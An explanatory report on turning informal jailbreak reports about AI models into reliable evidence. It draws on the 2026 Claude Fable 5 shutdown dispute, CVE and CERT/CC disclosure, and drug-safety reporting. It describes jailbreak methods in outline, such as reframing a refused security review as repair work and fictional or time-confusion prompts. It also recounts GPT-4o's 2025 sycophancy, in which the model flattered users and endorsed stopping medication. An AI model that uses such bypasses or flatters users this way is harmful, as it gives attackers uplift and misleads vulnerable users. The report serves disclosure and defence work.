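# Turning informal jailbreak reports into reliable evidence when AI models keep changing

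## What a jailbreak report is and why it is hard to trust

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as writing code for a cyberattack or explaining how to make a weapon. People who find one often announce it in a social media post, a screenshot or an email. A jailbreak report is any such account that nobody has yet checked, whether it is a casual post or a structured submission. Developers, researchers and governments act on these reports, sometimes within hours. But a typical report shows one success and leaves out the failed attempts, and the product may have changed by the time anyone tries to repeat the jailbreak.

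Many jailbreaks work for only one request or a handful, but a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of an early ChatGPT jailbreak in which users could attach the same block of text to almost any question, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or prohibited sexual content, and get an answer.

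A jailbreak exposes a flaw, meaning conditions or behaviour that let a system violate its stated or implied safety or security policy. The term is broader than "software vulnerability", and it also covers failures that involve no jailbreak, such as a chatbot showing one customer another customer's data. An incident is a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. A researcher who tricks a model into writing attack code in an authorised test has found a flaw. An incident occurs if a criminal then uses the same method to break into a hospital's network.

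### Same prompt, same name, different result

A language model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so an identical prompt can bring a refusal on one attempt and compliance on the next. The important measure is therefore the success rate, the share of repeated attempts in which a jailbreak obtains the forbidden behaviour. Suppose the rate is 5% and the attempts are independent. A hobbyist who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one success to post online. A company engineer who tries the same prompt three times has an 86% chance of seeing only refusals, so their reports can contradict each other even if both are honest.

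The developer can also change any part of the deployed product without renaming it. The parts are the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a system prompt of standing instructions, safety classifiers, tools, settings, and routing rules that decide which model answers. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or outputs and can block or reroute them.

Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, changed almost immediately. It launched with an invisible restriction on helping people develop advanced language models. The model still answered such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. Test results from before and after that change would therefore come from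 two different systems with the same name.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Fable 5's first month illustrates nearly every difficulty with jailbreak reports. Anthropic launched it on 9 June together with Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's own chronology, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much heavier safeguards and had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handle sensitive requests.

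Claims of jailbreaks began the same day. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses at the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours of getting access, the team got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team had extended the method to tasks in which the model takes several steps with software tools, but it worked only "sometimes" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

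A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator online posted what he described as Fable 5's full system prompt, followed by a thread of jailbreak screenshots. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, by alphasignalai, dates the prompt post to within about a day of launch and the thread to the day after. He claimed to have used several AI agents together to obtain useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

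SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected the claim. After examining the examples, the company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. It said the rest contained only general information already in public sources and gave no meaningful uplift (what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing means). It also argued that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals leaves the separate classifiers in place, and that a true jailbreak must defeat those core safeguards and give real help toward something dangerous.

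That last argument depends on a narrow definition of a jailbreak. CNAS defines a jailbreak as any added text that tricks a system into answering a forbidden request, even if the answer is trivial. Anthropic had moved closer to this usage by 30 June, when it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards and described those reported so far for Fable 5 as "minor". The broader definition is more useful for sorting reports, because whether a bypass happened and whether it mattered are separate questions that need different evidence.

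The report with the largest consequences never appeared on social media. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

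The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which Anthropic was given a 90-minute deadline and told of a national security threat, without details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department export-control order barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, less than four days after Fable 5 became public.

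The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned under the same name on 1 July, with an additional classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

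### What Amazon's report showed

Most of what outsiders know about the report's contents comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist to whom Anthropic showed it privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused. When they reframed the request as ordinary repair work, it complied, and they used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this routine defensive work rather than a bypass. But a model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so the same exchange could also help an attacker.

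Anthropic argued that the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. On the night of the order, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it said other public models could match what the report showed. In its later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

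This comparison is good evidence about the results in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, because it doesn't show how much the same rewording would have helped someone working on harder code, where Haiku fails and the model beneath Fable 5 does not. Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June its officials told the government that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. On 30 June the company called it a method of bypassing the safeguards, though one that exposed only a borderline behaviour blocked "out of an abundance of caution".

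Officials considered the evidence far more serious. They told Fox Business that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied any refusal. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a copy of the letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, justified the order by the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would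 deploy the models.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau administers export controls, reportedly told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Kessler also said that other agencies had not conducted a review and did not need to, according to S&P Global. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. With that wording, he conceded nothing about the risks in early June. He also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

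The public record better supports Anthropic's reading, since the company named the models it compared and officials did not publicly demonstrate the wider access they alleged. But almost all of that record comes from Anthropic or from an expert whom Anthropic chose. Outsiders could not read Amazon's report or the government's evaluation. Neither Anthropic's two statements nor Moussouris's post gives the number of attempts behind Amazon's successes. Unnamed sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Nolan found no account of the evidence. Outsiders also could not settle the matter by experiment, because the model was offline from the night of 12 June and Fable 5 returned with a different set of classifiers.

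### Which report caused the shutdown

Published accounts even disagree about which report prompted the order. Early coverage in SiliconANGLE linked it to the British institute's announcement, but also noted a Wall Street Journal report that pointed to Amazon. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* attributed the government's alarm to both Amazon and another researcher. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a post for the AI bug-bounty company 0DIN, named Pliny's viral thread as the immediate cause. Anthropic names the Amazon report, and press reconstructions of the calls on 11 and 12 June support that account.

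People also repeated disputed claims as fact. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), for example, stated in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". A researcher who later counted such posts as separate confirmations would be counting the same claim more than once.

### Four questions for any collection of reports

It can be hard to tell whether several reports describe the same failure. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround. Axios reported only that five other companies had called the government, and Anthropic understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak. Six independent discoveries would be strong evidence that a bypass is easy to find, but if six companies passed along a single discovery, their reports should count as one.

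It can be hard to tell from a jailbreak report which system produced the output. Pliny's screenshots showed Fable 5's name, but Anthropic said that some of the outputs came from elsewhere. Readers could not check either claim from the images.

Hall reports that 11 jailbreaks from 0DIN's existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. These figures are counts of techniques that worked, so they do not show how often any one technique succeeded or how often real users tried it. The shutdown also cut the Fable 5 test short.

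People can disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Amazon's result looked grave to officials who saw it as a breach in the barrier around Mythos, but trivial to engineers who could get the same output from a cheaper model. They had no agreed measure of severity, and Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Two older systems and four positions

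In software security, a public scheme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each vulnerability an identifier, so that a vendor, a customer and a researcher can be sure they are discussing the same one. When Moussouris wrote that Amazon's team had used code "with known CVEs", she could expect her colleagues to know what kind of test material that was.

Drug regulators receive reports that resemble jailbreak screenshots. Doctors and patients can report harm they suspect a medicine caused, a practice known as spontaneous reporting. A single report rarely proves that the drug was the cause, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble. Analysts therefore search all the reports for a signal, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not by itself establish a cause.

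Proposals for handling jailbreak reports fall into four broad groups. The first is to catalogue each flaw publicly under its own identifier, as CVE does for software. The second is to look for statistical patterns across many reports, as in drug safety, and put little weight on any single one. The third, more sceptical, is to accept only repeated tests under recorded conditions as evidence and to treat reports as tips about what to test. The last is to leave the work to the AI companies, which hold the usage logs and can change the product.

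## The case for cataloguing jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities

A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak often has no good way to report it. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, has had more success getting developers to respond, but they dispute how serious a finding is and promise no action. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that software security solved this problem decades ago.

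On this view, every flaw should get a written record with its own identifier. All affected developers should hear about it in time to fix it, and the public should eventually learn what happened. The finder gets credit, and no company can keep the finding secret indefinitely.

A "CVE for AI" could mean several things, because in software several institutions share the work of handling vulnerabilities. CVE names them, the US National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity, and coordination centres bring finders and software makers together. Some of these jobs carry over to jailbreaks much better than others.

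### How a software vulnerability gets its number

The CVE programme began in 1999. The non-profit MITRE maintains it, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a CVE record begins when someone, usually the finder, asks for an identifier.

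The request normally goes to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation allowed to issue identifiers within a defined scope. Many are software makers that number vulnerabilities in their own products. Others are bug-bounty companies, researchers or national response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an identifier. MITRE will consider a request from the finder if the software maker isn't a numbering authority and either refuses to request an identifier or doesn't answer.

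The authority decides how many vulnerabilities the report describes, if any. It can reserve an identifier while it waits for further details. To publish the record, it needs a description that gives the type of vulnerability, the vendor and the affected code. It rejects the identifier if the finding doesn't qualify, there was a reporting error, or the finder withdraws the request.

A CVE record can be in one of three states: reserved, published or rejected. "Disputed" is only a tag, as board members explain in *CVE Records States and Tags*, a CVE Program podcast episode. The tag means that the vendor or another authoritative body challenges the vulnerability's validity, and it can stay in place indefinitely. A record can therefore remain public while the vendor denies that anything is wrong, which would have suited the argument over Amazon's Fable 5 report.

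Published records usually reach the National Vulnerability Database within an hour. NIST then chooses which records to "enrich". An analyst reads and labels the references in each chosen record, searches for other public information and assigns a standard category of weakness. The analyst adds a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) if the record lacks one, and writes a machine-readable statement of which products and versions are vulnerable. After a colleague checks the result, a company's security software can compare the machine-readable statement with a list of what the company runs.

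Cataloguing a vulnerability doesn't repair the product, and MITRE and the numbering authorities don't help with fixes. The CVE rules also don't require any particular disclosure policy.

### A catalogue under strain

In April 2025, MITRE disclosed that its government contract for the CVE programme was about to expire with no renewal in place, and CISA extended it for 11 months at the last minute. The contract was worth $57.8 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. A MITRE vice-president said CISA had found "incremental funding" to keep the work going, but CISA's Hartman later insisted there had been no funding issue, only a problem of contract administration. GovTech reported that a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, launched the same week as the extension to secure the programme's long-term independence.

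The immediate danger has passed. In January 2026 the programme's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article reposted on longform.social (2026). A planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

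The backlog has proved harder to deal with. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind (NIST, 2026). On 15 April 2026, it stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritizes vulnerabilities that CISA lists as already exploited, and those in software that is used by the federal government or classed as critical. NIST moved all backlogged records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when a numbering authority has supplied one.

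The CVE programme is publishing vulnerability records at a growing rate, largely because AI now helps researchers find vulnerabilities. It had published more than 67,000 records for 2026 by mid-September, according to *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026). That month, CISA issued a plan to improve the records' quality. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) said that the plan did not deal with software identifiers and that CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress.

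Assigning a number to a vulnerability takes little effort, but analysing it takes skilled people. A jailbreak catalogue could run short of analysts sooner than a software catalogue, because a small change of wording can produce a new variant. 0DIN's catalogue already holds more than a hundred techniques. A catalogue that accepted every variant could fill with entries that nobody had tested.

### One flaw, many vendors

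Software makers and researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected developers about a flaw first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has organised this process since 1988. When someone reports a flaw, CERT/CC notifies each vendor whose product may have it. Vendors can say whether their products are affected and what they have done. CERT/CC then publishes a numbered note that credits the finder and includes each vendor's reply or records that it sent none.

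CERT/CC built VINCE, an online platform for this work, in 2020. CISA also used VINCE until 17 September 2026, when CISA switched to a version it manages itself, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026).

CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks this way. In November 2024, David Kuszmar found that he could bypass ChatGPT-4o's safeguards by confusing the model about the historical period. He tried and failed to reach OpenAI, according to SC Media, and went to CERT/CC instead. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published its note 45 days later.

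That note, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), contains much more than a screenshot could. CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway, which suggests that one safeguard detected the request while another let the answer through. Staff found that one of the two routes worked without a login. The note includes OpenAI's statement and describes the jailbreak as mitigated. But it omits the number of failed attempts and identifies the system only as ChatGPT-4o, a name that covers many configurations.

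A second CERT/CC note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on 25 April 2025, shows how much the process depends on vendors' cooperation. One jailbreak used a fictional scenario and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The other asked the model how it should not reply, and affected seven. Both worked with almost the same wording on every affected service, which is strong evidence of a shared weakness. CERT/CC rated them low in severity on their own.

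CERT/CC listed seven vendors as notified, five on 6 March and the last, X, only 17 days before publication. Microsoft is not on that list, although the note names its Copilot service as affected. Only DeepSeek's entry contains a statement, in which the company called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak is "Not Affected", although the note also lists it among the affected services. The other six vendors have the status "Unknown". Yet according to the note's "Solution" section, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but readers cannot tell which vendors made changes.

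The copy that CERT/CC publishes for automated tools contains even less information. Its format allows only two statuses, affected and not affected, so the product list omits the six vendors whose status is unknown. DeepSeek is still listed, as not affected. A company that relied on those fields to check its suppliers would find no affected products.

These notes establish dates, credit the finders and give everyone a common reference. They are much weaker evidence of how often a jailbreak worked, on which version, or whether it still works. Neither has a CVE identifier. The Zero Day Initiative, a bug-bounty programme, gave a ChatGPT policy bypass its own number and a CVSS score of 6.5 in *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), but that advisory's CVE field is also empty.

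### Adapting disclosure to AI

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) tried to keep the software process while replacing the parts that don't work for machine learning. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope, so developers would first have to write down that purpose and scope. The natural place is the model card, a summary of uses and limits that developers publish with a model. If people commonly used the model for something the developer had not foreseen, the scope would expand to cover it.

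Cattell and colleagues propose an automated system to help people submit and reproduce problems, and an independent panel to settle disputes. They want a panel because both sides can mislead. Someone reporting a problem can collect a damning set of examples from a system's ordinary mistakes. A vendor can dismiss a valid report by saying that the system is within its normal error rate, which outsiders can't check. They also propose an equivalent of CVE, called Common Flaws and Exposures.

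In a 2025 paper, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues found the channels for reporting AI flaws cumbersome and incompatible with one another. They favoured accepting every kind of flaw, without asking finders to decide first whether theirs counted as a security vulnerability. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned that idea into a working form in *FLARE-AI*.

They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Recipients said they needed to know whether a finder had made the flaw public or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked. Most forms collected the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the finder had accessed it.

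Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. People who find flaws wanted short forms, while those who would receive the reports wanted detail. In some sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and the team fixed problems that held them up, such as missing "unknown" options.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the submission and brings up guidance on the proper authorities, since possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions appear next. The form requires only six fields, but a finder can fill in up to 30.

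The finder's choice of affected model then generates a list of developers, coordinators and incident databases to notify. One machine-readable report can go to all of them. Finders can edit the list, or download the report and send it themselves.

Much of that delivery did not yet work when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called it a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For other organisations, it produced a file and a list of intended recipients. Longpre and colleagues left it to later research to measure whether the tool brings in more reports or speeds up fixes, so for now the evidence for it is mostly expert approval of the design.

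FLARE-AI also keeps no central store of reports. This protects details of unfixed flaws from theft, but it means that the tool delivers reports without cataloguing them, so any lasting public record depends on what the recipients do.

### Who would run the catalogue

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year, check who submitted them, and grade them on a single severity scale with help from outside specialists. It would notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. The finder could then publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the labs. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people jailbroke each model, how severe the jailbreaks were, and how long fixes took.

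Both authors have a stake in the idea, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models. But CERT/CC's April 2025 note supports their main complaint, because even an established coordinator got only one recorded reply about a jailbreak that affected most of the industry. A clearinghouse might get more replies if the labs agreed to fund and answer it, though it would then depend on them for money.

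CNAS proposes that two US government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), run a standing process for new jailbreaks. They would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models and assess the risk. They would then share the results across the government and decide how to disclose them safely. Under this process, someone other than Anthropic could have compared Fable 5 with rival models. But CNAS sets no deadline for disclosure, and the NSA, as an intelligence agency, has reasons to keep a useful attack secret, so the embargo in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan would better protect the public record.

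Any such body would also need separate deadlines for a first assessment and for a fix. CERT/CC gave OpenAI 45 days, which is reasonable for a fix, but a clearinghouse could have influenced the Fable 5 order only if it had given officials a first technical judgement within hours.

Gold Eagle is a new government clearinghouse for ordinary software vulnerabilities. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that official promises about the programme were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

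### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The main objection to all these plans is that a jailbreak isn't the sort of thing CVE catalogues. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that hostile prompts and similar failures look like vulnerabilities but fall outside the CVE definition. The CVE programme's own AI working group leaned towards the same view when it told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves.

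The definition is less decisive than NVIDIA suggests. Its first half requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a model can explain how to make a weapon without harming any of them. But the second half covers behaviour that violates "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer that trains a model to refuse weapons requests plainly has a policy.

A bigger obstacle is that the CVE Program tells numbering authorities not to count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. Safety classifiers are detectors, and their developers admit that the classifiers are imperfect, so a narrow jailbreak would probably not get a CVE number. A universal jailbreak is more likely to qualify, because it suggests that the safeguard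 itself doesn't work.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets AI companies number vulnerabilities they find in other organisations' software, if they supply reproducible evidence, have a human validate it and check for duplicates. The pilot's requirements do not mention jailbreaks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary status as numbering authorities. Anthropic's scope includes its own software and services, according to Callahan at Forkast, so if the programme began to accept jailbreaks, the company would get the first say on whether a jailbreak of Claude deserved a number.

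A deeper difficulty is that no clear line separates a working language model from a broken one. Cattell and colleagues make this point themselves, using a spam filter as an example. Everyone expects a filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands may change little. A report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Likewise, a jailbreak catalogue should record the method and how reliably it works, and a single bad answer should be treated as a reason to investigate.

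Developers also cannot always remove a jailbreak as they would a coding error. Google rejects disclosure programmes for jailbreaks partly because it believes that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports their claim. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique almost every time but raises more false alarms. That is a real fix, but recording the jailbreak only as "fixed" would leave out the remaining failures and the false alarms. An honest record would give the success rate before and after the change, along with the harmless requests that the new safeguard blocks.

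Readers of a public record can also do less about a jailbreak than about a software vulnerability. A hospital can use a vulnerability's identifier to find and install the right update, but a ChatGPT user has nothing to install because only OpenAI can change the system. CVE has a tag for hosted services, but Cattell and colleagues found that identifiers for such services were rare. A public record of jailbreaks mainly helps other developers whose models may share the weakness, researchers who want to avoid repeating work, and officials who need to know what a headline refers to.

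The non-profit evaluator Transluce applies the software approach only to some model flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also be able to cause concrete harm soon by giving attackers meaningful help, and it must have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce expects only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses to qualify, mainly universal jailbreaks and those that unlock dangerous cyber or biological abilities.

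For these, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait while the developer makes a good-faith effort at a fix. It may also warn other companies whose systems could have the same problem. It can withhold dangerous details from the public. It may also keep some attack prompts from the developer, to check later whether the developer fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples it had seen.

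Transluce decides case by case whether to give a developer advance notice of behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech. Keeping a flaw secret may do more harm than good if no fix is available and the public could use the information to choose a safer product.

This split answers much of the objection, because it reserves the embargo and the deadline for problems that somebody can define and fix. The split works well for the UK AI Security Institute's work toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon's finding is harder to place, because Anthropic could fix it but disagreed with the government about whether it gave attackers any real help. With Transluce's criteria, they would have known which facts they needed to establish, but somebody would still have had to run the tests.

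## The case for counting reports like drug side effects

A public catalogue deals with one flaw at a time, after somebody has recognised it, so it is little help to a user who has had one strange conversation with a chatbot and cannot tell whether anything is wrong with the product. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that somebody should collect that user's account anyway. One account proves little about a system, but many similar accounts of the same system are evidence that something in it needs attention.

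The proposal, called aggregated individual reporting, has three components. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves. Certain results then lead to action, such as returning to the previous version of a model.

The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital that uses an AI note-taker, or an outside body such as a charity. A developer knows when it changed the product and can change it back, but it can keep quiet about what it finds. An outside body can bring in the press or the courts, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money.

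This approach differs from a complaints desk because it links the combined result to an action. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from studying them together. Analysts of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run, search the combined reports for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. FLARE-AI is closer to the complaints bureau because it only passes reports on.

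### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The main example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained that the model now praised almost anything they proposed. Some posted conversations in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

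OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and released the update anyway. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up.

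The update also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. Ratings record whether a reply pleased someone, and flattery often does. The complaints were more useful because they described what the model had done. A reporting scheme that collected only scores could have led to the same wrong conclusion as OpenAI's trial.

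OpenAI says it was watching early usage and internal signals as well as user feedback, so the complaints may not have been decisive on their own. Dai and colleagues also think this failure was unusually well suited to social media, because it seemed to affect everyone and the examples were funny or alarming. Likes and reposts on X showed how many people had noticed the same thing. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners whose delusions ChatGPT appeared to have reinforced for weeks. OpenAI made no comparable announcement about those cases. They were probably harder to fix than a bad update, but the researchers suspect long personal stories also looked less like evidence of a pattern.

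A more systematic reading of Reddit might have helped. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum, dating from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to learn recurring themes from the posts and a statistical test to detect whether a chosen theme was growing. When they replayed the posts in order, the test raised an alert about people using ChatGPT for therapy. The alert was dated 29 October 2024, about six months before the flattery episode.

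They chose the therapy theme by hand, knowing it had already become important. A theme about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert at about the same time, but it is unclear whether anyone would have thought it worth investigating. The posts also do not show how common a behaviour is. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, at least 30% of the complaints about it involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, whereas an industry study had found that such uses made up under 2% of ChatGPT messages. Dai and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much these uses matter to people, which is plausible.

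### From a complaint to a coded report

Drug regulators have spent decades turning scattered complaints into reports they can count. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in March 2026, requires a valid case report to include at least a suspected reaction or other relevant observation, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. A company that receives an incomplete report should try to get the missing details.

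The reporter doesn't have to show that the drug caused the harm. Regulators treat a spontaneously reported event as a suspected reaction even if the reporter gives no opinion about the cause. This low standard suits a system that relies on the number of reports, because requiring proof would exclude most of the early ones.

A jailbreak report could have a similar minimum: the forbidden behaviour, the conversation in which it happened, the product and version, and a person to contact. Many screenshots would not meet this minimum because they leave out the version.

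Under the guideline, drug companies don't have to search social media platforms that they don't control. If an employee happens to see a suspected reaction there, the company must assess it as a spontaneous report. If the company finds the same post during a planned search, it must label the report as solicited. AI developers would need the same distinction, because a company that starts searching for jailbreaks will find more of them even if its model hasn't changed.

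Before counting reports, someone has to decide which ones describe the same kind of event. Drug regulators use a shared medical vocabulary called MedDRA. *Adverse Event Enrichment Tests Using VAERS* (Li and Zhao, 2020) explains that MedDRA has five levels and that VAERS codes its reports at the second most detailed, where each term stands for a distinct symptom, sign or disease. Narrower terms would split similar cases across categories, and broader ones would group unrelated illnesses together.

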